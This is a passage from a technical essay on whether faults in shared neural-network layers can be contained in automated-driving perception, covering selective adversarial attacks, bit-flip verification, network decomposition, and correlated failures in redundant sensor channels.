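This result applies to attacks on all tasks together. It doesn't cover a perturbation that affects only pedestrian detection, and Mao and colleagues say that attacks on a single task are more effective against that task. The formula also describes average behaviour under very small perturbations, so it can't rule out an image on which all the tasks fail.

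Mao and colleagues compared a multi-task network with a single-task one, while Sobh and colleagues compared tasks within one network, so their findings do not contradict each other. A second task can make pedestrian detection harder to disturb even if the disturbances that succeed spread to both outputs.

### Damage to one task alone

Later experiments damaged one task and spared the rest, even though all of them used the same encoder. Guo and colleagues repeated their attacks with the added condition that the other tasks should do no worse than on the original images. These are the Cityscapes results, again with changes of at most 4 per colour value:

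| Task under attack | Kind of attack | Object segmentation | Part segmentation | Disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54.2 | 51.8 | 81.5 |
| Object segmentation | Ordinary | 20.5 | 35.0 | 119.7 |
| Object segmentation | Selective | 17.1 | 52.8 | 81.2 |
| Part segmentation | Ordinary | 34.0 | 21.7 | 111.2 |
| Part segmentation | Selective | 54.4 | 18.2 | 80.0 |
| Disparity | Ordinary | 25.8 | 26.7 | 490.2 |
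| Disparity | Selective | 56.4 | 52.0 | 644.1 |

Higher scores are better for the two segmentation tasks, and lower errors are better for disparity. In all three cases, the selective attack harmed its target more than the ordinary attack did, while the other two tasks stayed at their original level or improved slightly. They improved because the attack method used the correct answers for those tasks. Natural disturbances such as glare or rain aren't guided in this way, so these results don't suggest that they would leave the other tasks unaffected.

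Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, achieved something similar with less information. In networks that recognise several attributes of faces or clothes, they attacked one task as if its head and training labels were unavailable. They report that their method degraded that task at least 20% more than existing methods did, with only a limited effect on the others. Shared weights therefore also create a security problem. If a supplier builds the camera on a publicly available encoder, an attacker may be able to harm pedestrian detection without access to the pedestrian head.

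Selective damage is possible because the heads respond to different directions in h. This is also why an error of (−0.1, −0.2) in the two-number example made the camera miss the pedestrian but not the sign.

The selective results are not evidence of containment. Every row of the table uses the same Cityscapes network, and every attack has the same limit on the perturbation. Yet an attack on disparity either cut part segmentation by almost half or left it intact, depending on which changes the researchers chose. Coupling therefore depends on the tasks and the input, so developers cannot capture it with a single measurement of a network.

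A single image on which both outputs fail disproves containment, but however many images make only one output fail, another might still make both fail. A memory protection unit, by contrast, blocks a faulty program's forbidden writes regardless of the data being written.

Measurements can still support a limited claim if developers count how often outputs fail together on the same image. As with regression tests, the claim covers only the tested conditions. If pedestrian detection and its intended backup never fail together on 3,000 independent low-sun images, the rate of joint failure in low sun is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The test sets no limit for fog, a scratched lens or a deliberately altered road sign.

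## Attempts to separate functions inside one network

A mathematical proof could cover every image in a defined set, rather than only the images used in a test. Developers might also restructure a network so that its functions share less of the network. If either approach worked well enough, developers could keep the efficiency of a single network and still show that a fault in one function does not affect the other.

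### What a proof would have to specify

A proof of containment needs a set of faults Φ, a set of images X, and a bound δ on how far the protected output may change. With y_A(x) for the pedestrian score of the undamaged network and y_A(x, f) for the score under fault f, the claim is:

```
|y_A(x, f) − y_A(x)| ≤ δ     for every fault f in Φ and every image x in X
```

In the two-number example, the encoder multiplies two earlier values a1 and a2 by the weights w1 and w2, both 0.5, so the pedestrian score is w1 a1 + 2 w2 a2. Suppose X contains every image with a1 between 0.7 and 0.9 and a2 between 0.5 and 0.7, and Φ contains every change of up to 0.1 in one of the weights. Changing w1 shifts the score by at most 0.09 and changing w2 by at most 0.14, so δ is 0.14. Without a fault, the lowest score is 0.85. With a fault, the score is still at least 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so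 the camera still reports the pedestrian.

This proof is complete, but only for these two sets. If the weights are 8-bit integers and Φ includes a flip of the top bit, w2 can change from 0.5 to about −0.5. That lowers the score by up to 1.4, and the camera can miss the pedestrian. If glare reduces a2 to 0.1, the image lies outside X, and the camera can miss the pedestrian even without a fault.

Enlarging X can't fix the glare case either. The bound limits the difference between a damaged network and the undamaged one, and an error triggered by an input is already present in the undamaged network. Ruling out such errors would require a specification of the correct output for every image, and no such specification exists. Updates are easier to handle because the new network can be compared with the old one. Freezing the encoder and the pedestrian head keeps the pedestrian output the same for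 every image, which amounts to a proof with δ = 0.

### Proofs against bit flips

Proofs of this form exist for small networks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present a tool called BFAVerifier for networks with integer weights. The user specifies a region of inputs, a condition on the output and the number of bits that may flip. The tool then takes each weight or bias in turn:

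1. It replaces the number with a range that contains every value the flips could produce.
2. It calculates upper and lower bounds for every neuron, layer by layer.
3. If the bounds show that the output condition always holds, no flip in this parameter is dangerous.
4. Otherwise, it passes the parameter to a slower, exact optimisation method, because the bounds are cautious and may have raised a false alarm.

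Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons that recognise handwritten digits or advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They report that the tool could prove most of the networks safe from the specified flips. The formulation is not restricted to networks with one task, so an engineer could apply the condition to the pedestrian output alone. Containment can therefore be proved for at least some networks with shared weights.

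The tool is still far from handling a camera network. By default, the analysis covers faults in only one parameter at a time. A network with 10 million 8-bit weights has 80 million possible single-bit flips, and about 3 × 10¹⁵ ways to flip one bit in each of two weights. The fault set includes weights and biases but not activations or scale factors. A more basic problem is that the input region must be defined by linear constraints on the pixel values, which can describe small changes to one image but not "all images that contain a pedestrian".

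*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies how hard it is, in the worst case, to prove properties such as non-interference, which requires that an output reveal nothing about a designated part of the input. For ReLU networks, this problem is co-NP-complete. Checking a counterexample is quick, but every known method of proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is no harder than checking whether two networks are equivalent, and an existing equivalence checker can solve it.

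An engineer would want to prove non-interference for a transformer that processes a driver's infotainment requests together with camera data. This property would probably not hold in an ordinary transformer, because every token has at least a small effect on the others. The engineer would instead have to prove that the effect is small.

Verification gets harder when the weights are uncertain, because the verifier has to reason about products of unknown weights and activations. Wurm shows that proving safety for every combination of weights in a given range is complete for ∀ℝ, a complexity class that includes deciding whether a polynomial statement holds for all real numbers. Single bit flips are easier to verify because there are finitely many of them and each damaged network has fixed weights. Worst-case hardness doesn't mean that a particular network is hard to verify.

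Average errors are easier to calculate. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the expected squared error from random bit flips and shows when errors fade, add up or grow from layer to layer. This helps estimate failure rates, but it can't establish containment, because the average error can be small even if a few flips destroy the output. The experiments on language models found such flips.

### Splitting a trained network into components

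If proofs about an entangled network are so difficult, developers might look for separate parts within it. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define when a trained classifier has such parts. They split it into one component per class, and the split has to meet three conditions:

- **Same behaviour.** Near the decision boundaries, where a small change in the input changes the predicted class, the recombined components may disagree with the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
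- **Little overlap.** For any two components, the number of units they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, is at most γ.
- **Smaller size.** Each component leaves out at least a share η of the original's units.

In the experiments, ε was 0.1, γ was 0.5 and η was 0.3. The researchers counted an input as near a boundary if the gap between its two highest scores was among the smallest 20%.

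To extract the components, the method first generates inputs close to the decision boundaries. It perturbs an input until the prediction changes, then repeatedly halves the distance between the two versions. Then, for each class, it learns a mask that switches neurons or channels on or off while the weights stay frozen. It deletes the switched-off units, and the recombined classifier outputs the class whose component gives the highest score.

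The researchers applied this to the language model BERT-small and to two image classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small. They compared it with Wanda, an existing method for removing weights.

| Model and task | Method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, texts in 14 categories | Learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Passed |
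| BERT-small, news in 4 categories | Learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | Failed on behaviour |
| ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, images in 10 categories | Learned masks | Above the limit | Within the limit | Both failed on behaviour |
| BERT-small, texts in 14 categories | Wanda | 1.0% | 0.99 | Failed on overlap |

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can satisfy the definition but vision models can't, probably because vision models spread the information about each class over many shared features. The evidence for language transformers is weak, since one of the two language tasks failed. The result for vision models comes from two models and one dataset of small images, but it is discouraging and more relevant to a camera.

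Even passing the test would not establish containment, because the behaviour condition compares two undamaged networks, while containment concerns how a damaged network compares with an undamaged one. In the Wanda result, the split classifier made almost the same decisions as the original, but its components used almost the same units, so one damaged unit could affect every class.

The split that passed has the same problem to a lesser degree. Each component kept half of the units, so an overlap of 0.36 means the two most similar components shared about 53% of theirs. Removing all overlap would not be enough either, because the classifier picks the highest score. If a bit flip raises one component's score to 10³⁸, the classifier picks that component on every input, however well the other 13 work.

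Developers could give each component its own copy of the weights, which would protect it from bit flips in the other copies. This amounts to running separate networks, and the copies would still share the same learned errors. A faithful split has to keep these errors because the behaviour condition rewards agreement with the original network, even when the original is wrong.

The averages also hide weak components. In the worst of the 14 classes, the component disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs near a boundary. The combined classifier passed because the other components can compensate for such errors, but a pedestrian detector that had to work alone would have no other components to correct it.

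Lee and colleagues suggest training networks to be separable, for example by penalising neurons that respond to several classes, but they haven't tested this. All their splits divide one task by class, so it is unknown whether a network with several heads would split any better by function.

### A separate encoder for each sensor

Kirchner and colleagues build in separation from the start, but between sensors instead of functions. In their concept, each sensor has its own encoder, attention layers fuse the encoders' outputs in a shared latent space (a common representation), and a decoder for each task reads the result:

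```
camera --> E_cam ---+                  +--> D_A --> pedestrian positions
                    +--> fusion --> z --|
lidar  --> E_lid ---+                  +--> D_B --> speed-limit sign
```

If the camera encoder fails and its output disappears, the lidar encoder still supplies features. The researchers expect degraded but acceptable operation if those features contain enough information for the task. This is plausible for detecting pedestrians, whose shape a lidar can measure, but much less so for reading the number printed on a sign.

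A camera encoder that keeps running but produces wrong values is harder to tolerate. The paper compares the fusion to the voting in conventional redundant systems, but the two respond differently to a wrong value. Suppose three encoders should each report 1 for a pedestrian, and one reports −10 instead. A voter that takes the median still gets 1. An average with equal weights gives about −2.7, and the system misses the pedestrian. Attention might learn to give a faulty encoder less weight, but it might also give that encoder more, since the weights depend on the encoders' values.

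If the fault is in the fusion layers, z is wrong and both decoders receive it. Having several sensors doesn't help, because all their data pass through the faulty part. A fault in D_A affects only pedestrian detection, but no other decoder takes over that function.

| Fault | What it reaches | Does the design tolerate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera encoder falls silent | Its share of z | Intended, if the lidar data suffice |
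| Camera encoder outputs wrong values | z, and through it both functions | Depends on the learned attention weights |
| Fusion layers compute a wrong z | Both functions | No |
| Pedestrian decoder fails | Pedestrian detection | No, but sign reading continues |

The paper tests none of these cases. Its implementation uses one vision transformer for both sensors, so even the first two rows do not apply to it as written. In both versions, pedestrian detection and sign reading share everything up to their decoders.

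### Checked interfaces between modules

Another approach accepts that each learned module is entangled internally, and instead controls what passes between modules. Schuler and colleagues call such a control point a symbolic seam. It has a declared data format, versioned rules and a log of each check. At a seam after the camera network, the format might require a list of objects with a position and a confidence for each, and the rules might reject a pedestrian reported as moving at 200 km/h.

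For modules with random variation, the declaration can include statistical properties such as calibration, which means that about 90% of the detections reported with 90% confidence are correct. A seam can't check calibration on a single image, since one detection is either right or wrong.

A seam replaces an arbitrary vector with a few named quantities, which narrows the path from one function to another. If a model reuses its sign reading as input for pedestrian detection, a seam can restrict that input to the legal speed limits. This blocks an enormous value caused by a bit flip, but not a limit misread as 80 instead of 30. Similarly, a seam that passes a list of detected objects can still let through an empty list when a child is on the road. Schuler and colleagues acknowledge that seams make the declared interface checkable but don't guarantee the reasoning that builds on it.

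If both functions are in the same module, they still share the encoder. Developers could add an interface directly after the encoder, so that the heads receive named quantities instead of its output h. The heads would then lose any information that the developers had not named, and an error in the encoder could still make several of the quantities wrong at once. The researchers also concede that training everything together can improve performance because it exploits links between components.

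They also argue that after replacing a module, engineers need to revalidate only that module and the adjacent interfaces. That may be enough for the business assistant in their example, which handles approval rules. It is risky for emergency braking, because a new perception module can satisfy the same format and rules but miss pedestrians that the old one detected. The proposal includes a research agenda but no experiments.

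### Routing to experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with several alternative blocks, called experts. A small network, the router, selects one or a few of them for each token:

```
output = g_1 E_1(h) + g_2 E_2(h) + ... + g_n E_n(h)      (g_i = 0 for experts not selected)
```

Unlike attention weights, these weights are exactly zero for the experts that the router doesn't select. A fault in expert 2 therefore doesn't change the layer's output for any token that isn't routed to expert 2. If sign patches always went to expert 2 and pedestrian patches to expert 1, the fault wouldn't affect this layer's output for pedestrian patches.

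The containment usually ends at the next attention layer, which mixes the tokens again and carries the error from the sign patches to the pedestrian patches. Both functions also share the router, the attention layers and the step that turns the image into tokens. A fault in the router can send pedestrian patches to an expert that never learned to process them. If the router scores two experts at 0.51 and 0.49, a small error in h is enough to switch the patch from one expert to the other.

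The experts also need not correspond to functions, since training assigns tokens to experts in whatever way lowers the total loss. Developers can instead reserve experts for each function, which gives it private layers, much like an adapter. Lee and colleagues point out that modular architectures of this kind encourage specialisation but provide no formal criterion for when the parts are a valid decomposition.

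### Failure analysis inside the model

Engineers who can't separate the functions can still try to list the ways in which errors spread. HySAFE-AI (Pitale et al.) adapts two standard methods for this, failure modes and effects analysis and fault tree analysis. For the first, it divides an end-to-end driving model into parts such as the encoder, the latent denoiser (which removes noise from the internal representation) and the trajectory planner, and links the usual keywords to failures typical of AI. For instance, "incorrect value" in the latent denoiser corresponds to a hallucination, which leads the car to detect a pedestrian who isn't there. For the second, it replaces the single node for the model with branches for errors in the latent space and mistakes about motion.

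Each failure gets a risk number, the product of ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Hallucinations caused by low-precision activations in the denoiser score 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. The ratings are expert judgements, so the numbers can help set priorities but provide little information about failure rates.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a control loop and looks for unsafe control actions, such as a missing or late command. Ordinary STPA treats the driving model as a single controller, whereas UniSTPA examines the perception, navigation and planning modules inside it and covers development from data collection to deployment. One finding from a case study of a highway driving function is that the perception module detects small debris poorly. The analysis traces this to too few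 training examples, poor labels or an unsuitable network architecture, and derives a requirement for a dedicated dataset.

Another finding is that goals that share a model can interfere with each other. Training may put too much weight on efficient cruising and too little on safe merging. This is the same problem as a sign loss with too large a λ, and someone who analyzes only the finished car could easily miss it.

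For ordinary software, an entry in such a list leads to a measure that prevents the interference, such as a memory protection unit that blocks a stray write. An entry such as "wrong latent value hides a pedestrian" has no equivalent measure inside the network. Better data make the error rarer, and a monitor may catch its effects, but an error in the shared representation can still reach the output.

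HySAFE-AI lowers a risk score from 252 to 63 after mitigation only by improving the detection rating from 4 to 1. The severity and frequency ratings stay the same. It gives every mitigated failure in its analysis this best possible detection rating, without a test to support it. Some of these failures are remedied by cleaner data or different training, which should make errors rarer rather than easier to detect.

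Kou and colleagues likewise add monitors for perception and trajectories and leave formal and statistical guarantees to future work. One of their derived requirements even increases the coupling between modules, because it calls for faster sharing of internal features to prevent outdated predictions. Errors in those features then have another way to spread.

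## Separate networks and redundant channels

Since an error in shared layers can reach several outputs, the obvious remedy is to stop sharing the layers. Engineers can give each function its own network, so that a fault in sign reading has no path to pedestrian detection. They can also build several channels that all detect pedestrians, each a complete path from sensor to output, so that the car still brakes if one fails.

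Separate networks and redundant channels cannot replace each other. A pedestrian detector with its own network still misses people in low sun if its training left it with that weakness. Two redundant channels may each contain a multi-task network, and the redundancy does not make the functions within each network any less entangled.

### One network for each function

If the sign reader gets its own encoder, every weight and activation belongs to exactly one function, as partitioning requires. The memory protection unit can then stop the sign network from overwriting the pedestrian network's weights, and the operating system can give each network its own execution budget. Developers can also retrain the sign network without changing a single bit of the pedestrian network.

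The two networks still share the camera, the power supply and usually the accelerator chip. Ordinary partitioning measures, such as giving both networks read-only access to the image, deal with part of this sharing. A cracked lens can still disable both functions, but the coexistence rule covers only cascading failures, so separate networks are enough for the camera example. They may start from the same public encoder if each has its own copy of the weights, but the developers still have to justify at ASIL B whatever the pedestrian network inherits from it.

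The main drawback of separate networks is the extra computation and memory they need. In the running example, an encoder takes 20 milliseconds per image and a head takes 2. The shared network has 10 million 32-bit weights, 90% of them in the encoder. At 30 images per second, one processor has 33 milliseconds for each image.

| Design | Time per image | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, two heads | 24 ms | 40 MB |
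| Two networks | 44 ms | 76 MB |
| Two networks, signs on every third image | 29 ms on average | 76 MB |

There isn't enough time to run two full networks on all 30 images each second, but signs don't need to be read that often because speed limits change much more slowly. Reading signs on every third image solves the problem if the operating system can interrupt the sign network whenever the next pedestrian image arrives. A smaller encoder for the signs would also help.

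The effect of losing shared learning is harder to predict, because joint training improved some tasks and harmed others in the experiments described earlier. Standley and colleagues found that separate networks had a clear advantage when each was as large as the shared one, but not when they split the shared network's computation between them. So separation seems to reduce accuracy mainly when computation is limited or when joint training would have helped the tasks substantially.

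### The same function in several channels

How much redundant channels help depends partly on the rule for combining them. Let p be the probability that one channel misses a pedestrian, and q the probability that it demands braking for nothing. If the channels fail independently, the rules compare as follows:

| The car brakes if | Missed pedestrian | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel demands it | p | q |
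| Either of two channels demands it | p² | 2q − q² |
| Both of two channels demand it | 2p − p² | q² |
| At least two of three channels demand it | 3p² − 2p³ | 3q² − 2q³ |

With p and q both at 0.001, the "either" rule misses one pedestrian in a million but brakes falsely about twice in every thousand encounters. The main reason to add a third channel is that two-out-of-three voting keeps both error rates to about three in a million, because no channel can cause or prevent braking on its own.

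Whether the channels fail independently depends on the kind of fault. Two identical copies of a network on separate chips protect well against random hardware faults, because a particle that flips a bit in one chip usually doesn't affect the other. Comparing their outputs also reveals wrong activations, which a checksum over the weights can't detect. But identical copies are useless against errors from training, since both compute the same wrong answer from the same image.

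### Why different networks fail together

Giving the networks different weights helps only to the extent that it also gives them different weaknesses. Two pedestrian networks can have a good deal in common even if no number in one is a copy of a number in the other:

| What the networks have in common | How both can miss the same pedestrian | What engineers can change |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt on the lens covers her | Add a second sensor elsewhere on the car |
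| Training images | Few images show people in snow | Collect separate datasets |
| Labels | The labelling rules leave out people on scooters | Have separate teams write the rules |
| Pretrained ancestor | Both inherit features that lose low-contrast outlines | Start from different ancestors, or from scratch |
| Situation | A parked van hides her until the last second | Drive more slowly |

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives a similar list of common factors for language models that write and check software. Choosing another vendor removes few of these factors, because vendors train on overlapping public data. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

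The last row of the table is the hardest to remove. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that hard situations make failures coincide even when the developers of two versions have no contact with each other. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails in situation x, averaged over all the versions that the development process might have produced. The overall failure probability p is then the average of θ over all situations. Two versions developed independently both fail in situation x with probability θ(x)², and averaging this over the situations gives:

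```
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)
```

The variance is zero only if every situation is equally hard. Otherwise, the joint failure rate exceeds p². Suppose θ is 0.1 in 1% of situations, such as those with low sun, and zero in the rest. Then p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and if failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 10⁻⁶. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, because when one version fails, the situation is probably a hard one, where the other fails one time in ten rather than one time in a thousand.

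How the difficulty is distributed matters more than how many channels there are:

| Difficulty of the situations | One version fails | Both of two fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 everywhere | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| θ = 0.1 in 1%, otherwise 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| θ = 1 in 0.1%, otherwise 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

Redundancy provides no benefit in the last row. But a single version has the same failure rate in every row, so a developer who tests each network separately and reports only its average failure rate can't tell which row applies.

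The formula describes the average pair of networks that a process would produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that the developers make all their choices separately, which is not true if they share a dataset. Suppose half of all possible datasets lack images with low sun. A network trained on one of these misses a pedestrian in low sun with probability 0.2, and a network trained on any other dataset never does. The average is still 0.1. If the datasets are collected separately, both networks miss the pedestrian with probability 0.1² = 0.01. If the networks share a dataset, that probability is 0.2² when the dataset lacks low-sun images and zero otherwise. This averages 0.02, twice as high, although each network is as reliable as before.

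### When diversity beats independence

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different development methods, as *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) recounts. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

```
P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)
```

The covariance can be negative if the situations that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than two independent versions would. For example, suppose a camera channel has θ = 0.1 in the 1% of situations with low sun, a radar channel has θ = 0.1 in the 1% with a metal guard rail close to the pedestrian, and θ is 0 for each channel in all other situations. If low sun and a nearby guard rail never occur together, the two channels never fail together.

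This is the best argument for building channels on different physical principles, but the possible gain is small compared with the possible loss. In this example, a negative covariance can lower the joint rate by at most 10⁻⁶, since the rate can't fall below zero, while a positive one can raise it by almost 10⁻⁴. If only one low-sun situation in ten also involves a guard rail, the joint rate is 10⁻⁵, ten times what independence predicts. Engineers claiming better-than-independent performance would therefore have to show that the overlap is smaller than it would be by chance.

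Experiments with software have mostly found positive dependence between failures. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and according to Ghanem the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 48 programs by AI coding agents, which differed in the underlying model, the surrounding software and the programming language. The researchers counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Some of the faulty programs failed on inputs that the others handled, so the variety had some benefit.

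### An experiment on sharing a model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, deliberately varied how much two AI agents had in common, whereas studies of this kind usually compare systems that happen to differ. Each agent was a language model that carried out a small office task, such as applying a refund policy, adding up an order or checking a name against a watchlist. A program with fixed rules, rather than another model, decided whether each answer was right.

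The main part of the experiment had 18,000 tasks, 6,000 for each of three conditions. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and passed its result to the second. The second agent ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or Gemma 3, from a different vendor. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the results.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both, if independent | Odds ratio |
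|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 131 |
| Model from a different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 107 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails after the first has failed by the odds that it fails after the first has succeeded. A value of 1 means the failures are independent. When both agents used the same model, the odds that the second failed were about 11.5 to 1 after the first failed and 1 to 69 after it succeeded.

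A different model cut the odds ratio to between a sixth and a seventh, but the practical benefit was much smaller. When both agents ran the same model, the second agent succeeded on 8% of the tasks that the first had failed. It succeeded on 13% with Gemma 3, but on only 3% with the smaller model from the same vendor, because that model was weaker overall.

Because the second agent read the first agent's output, some of their joint failures may have been cascades rather than the result of common weaknesses. The researchers therefore also tested two arrangements, with fewer tasks, in which the agents received each task separately and never saw each other's answers, so failures couldn't cascade. The odds ratios implied by their figures were around 150 for two instances of the same model and between about 19 and 42 for different models. In one of these arrangements, two of the three agents always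 ran the same model, and the association between their failures didn't change significantly when the researchers replaced the third.

The results didn't consistently support the researchers' expectation that models from different vendors would fail together less often than different models from the same vendor. As with Ghanem's list, the supplier's name seems to be a poor guide to independence.

The odds ratios themselves don't transfer to perception. These agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, while a pedestrian detector fit for the road rarely fails. Joint failures can be at most about 2.5 times as frequent as under independence when failure rates are near 40%, and the pair with the same model was almost at that limit. The limit rises to 1,000 times when the failure rate is one in a thousand. The tasks also came from only six generators, and a few kinds of task that all the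 models found hard could account for much of the association.

The warning about common weights does carry over. Two copies of one perception network are a more extreme case than two instances of a language model, because the language model's answers vary a little from run to run. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ancestor probably lie between the first row of the table and the others, but the experiment didn't include such a pair. It also didn't test the effect of a second sensor, because every agent worked from text that described the same task, and the closest perception equivalent of that is two networks using one camera.

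In related work on conventional machine learning, cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues tested three models on network intrusions and hospital readmissions: a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a model that combines predictions. The models erred together about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, although the algorithms had little in common.

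### BMW's three-way vote

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and the driver does not have to watch the road. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the safety concept behind it with a simplified architecture:

```
camera --> objects --> safety distance kept? --+
radar  --> objects --> safety distance kept? --+--> 2 of 3 --> emergency brake
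lidar  --> objects --> safety distance kept? --+
```

Each channel tracks objects with its own sensor and requests braking when an obstacle in the lane comes too close. The voter counts these requests instead of comparing lists of objects, so it doesn't have to work out whether a blob on the radar and a shape in the image are the same pedestrian. In effect, the car brakes at the middle of the three distances at which the channels react. If one channel reacts at 40 metres, another at 35 metres and the third not at all, the car brakes at 35 metres.

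Werling and colleagues use an example to show how redundancy reduces the amount of testing. Suppose the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. A cautious estimate adds one miss to each count and two encounters to the total, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

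```
p1 p2 + p1 p3 + p2 p3 − 2 p1 p2 p3 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵
```

BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system. The calculation requires only a hundredth as many, but this reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the misses are independent. Even if no two of the misses involved the same pedestrian, BMW could conclude from 1,000 encounters only that joint misses occur in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence, and that limit is about 270 times the calculated value.

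Multiplying the channels' estimated miss rates doesn't always bring the result below the target, either. For a car that partly blocks the lane, the paper sets a target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and again assumes 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 trials, but it prints the three estimates ten times too low. With the correct values, the result is again 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the target. Even if the channels were independent, each would need roughly 2,450 trials without a miss to meet the target. The researchers say they chose the numbers for clarity, so this is a flaw in the example and not evidence about the car.

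The researchers support the framework's assumption by using different sensors and training the channels on independent datasets. They also look for influences that act on several parts of the system. Rain, for instance, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. They recommend modelling even a weak influence explicitly if it affects more than one channel, but concede that the strength of the dependence is difficult to estimate from very rare failures.

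The channels still share the voter, the brakes, the weather and anything that blocks the view from the whole car. BMW also did not use the redundancy to lower the integrity level of the individual channels.

### Mobileye's two world models

Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, divides perception into two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Its *True Redundancy* page describes a complete model of the surroundings for each channel, whereas many systems merge all the sensor data into a single model. The company says it has built development vehicles that drive on either channel alone. This design avoids the fusion layers discussed in the previous section, through which one error can reach everything.

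The company claims that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities. It therefore says that tens of thousands of hours of test data are enough for each channel, while a system that merges the data would need hundreds of millions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains the same kind of calculation. If two sensing systems each fail once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours. The paper calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figure of one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving gives a factor of 2,000.

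Using different sensors should make the channels less dependent, since low sun that dazzles a camera doesn't affect a radar. But both channels view the road from the same car, so a parked van can still hide a child from all of the sensors. Radar and lidar share a channel in this design, while BMW gives each its own. Mobileye also describes pattern recognition and triangulation as redundant methods of detecting vehicles within the camera channel, but both depend on the cameras. The two channels then feed the same driving policy, the software that decides how the car should move.

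The multiplication is Mobileye's claim, not a measurement of joint failures. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call a long average time between failures critical but not sufficient, and also require that the system eliminate unreasonable risk.

A second sensor can share the blind spot it was added to cover. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a small independent test of an experimental golf cart with a camera network and a lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the lidar failed to detect an obstacle there, or located it poorly. The problem hadn't appeared in simulation. The test involved only one golf cart, so it can't establish a failure rate.

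### NVIDIA's two software stacks

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV system combines two software stacks. One has separate stages for perception and planning, and NVIDIA describes it as safety-certified. The other is end-to-end, with a learned model that turns sensor data into driving decisions. This stack runs Alpamayo, a foundation model that processes images and language and outputs actions. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car with the software.

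The two stacks differ in their methods, not their sensors. A rule-based planner and a learned driving model probably make different mistakes, which is the situation Littlewood and Miller had in mind. But the certificate concerns how well one stack meets a standard, and two excellent stacks can still both fail on the same pedestrian. NVIDIA's description contains no figures on how often that happens.

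NVIDIA deploys the software on a common hardware platform, DRIVE Hyperion, so the stacks are likely to share sensors, computers and a power supply. If the certified stack's perception stage is a neural network trained on the same recordings as Alpamayo, the two could also share blind spots. How the car chooses between them matters a lot, because a stack that can drive the car alone is a redundant channel, while one that only vetoes the other's decisions is a monitor.

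### How much testing independence takes

Test data could settle how far the failures in such a design coincide, but a direct test needs about as much data as the multiplication was meant to save. Take two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a target of one joint failure in 10 million hours, which is the goal in the 2020 paper on sensors. Let β be the share of one channel's failures that coincide with a failure of the other:

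```
rate of joint failures = β × 10⁻⁴ per hour
target: 10⁻⁷ per hour    →    β must be at most 0.001
```

If β is 1%, the channels fail together once in a million hours and miss the target by a factor of ten. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 0.1%, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 independent failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this would take 30 million hours of driving. Testing the complete system for joint failures would take just as long.

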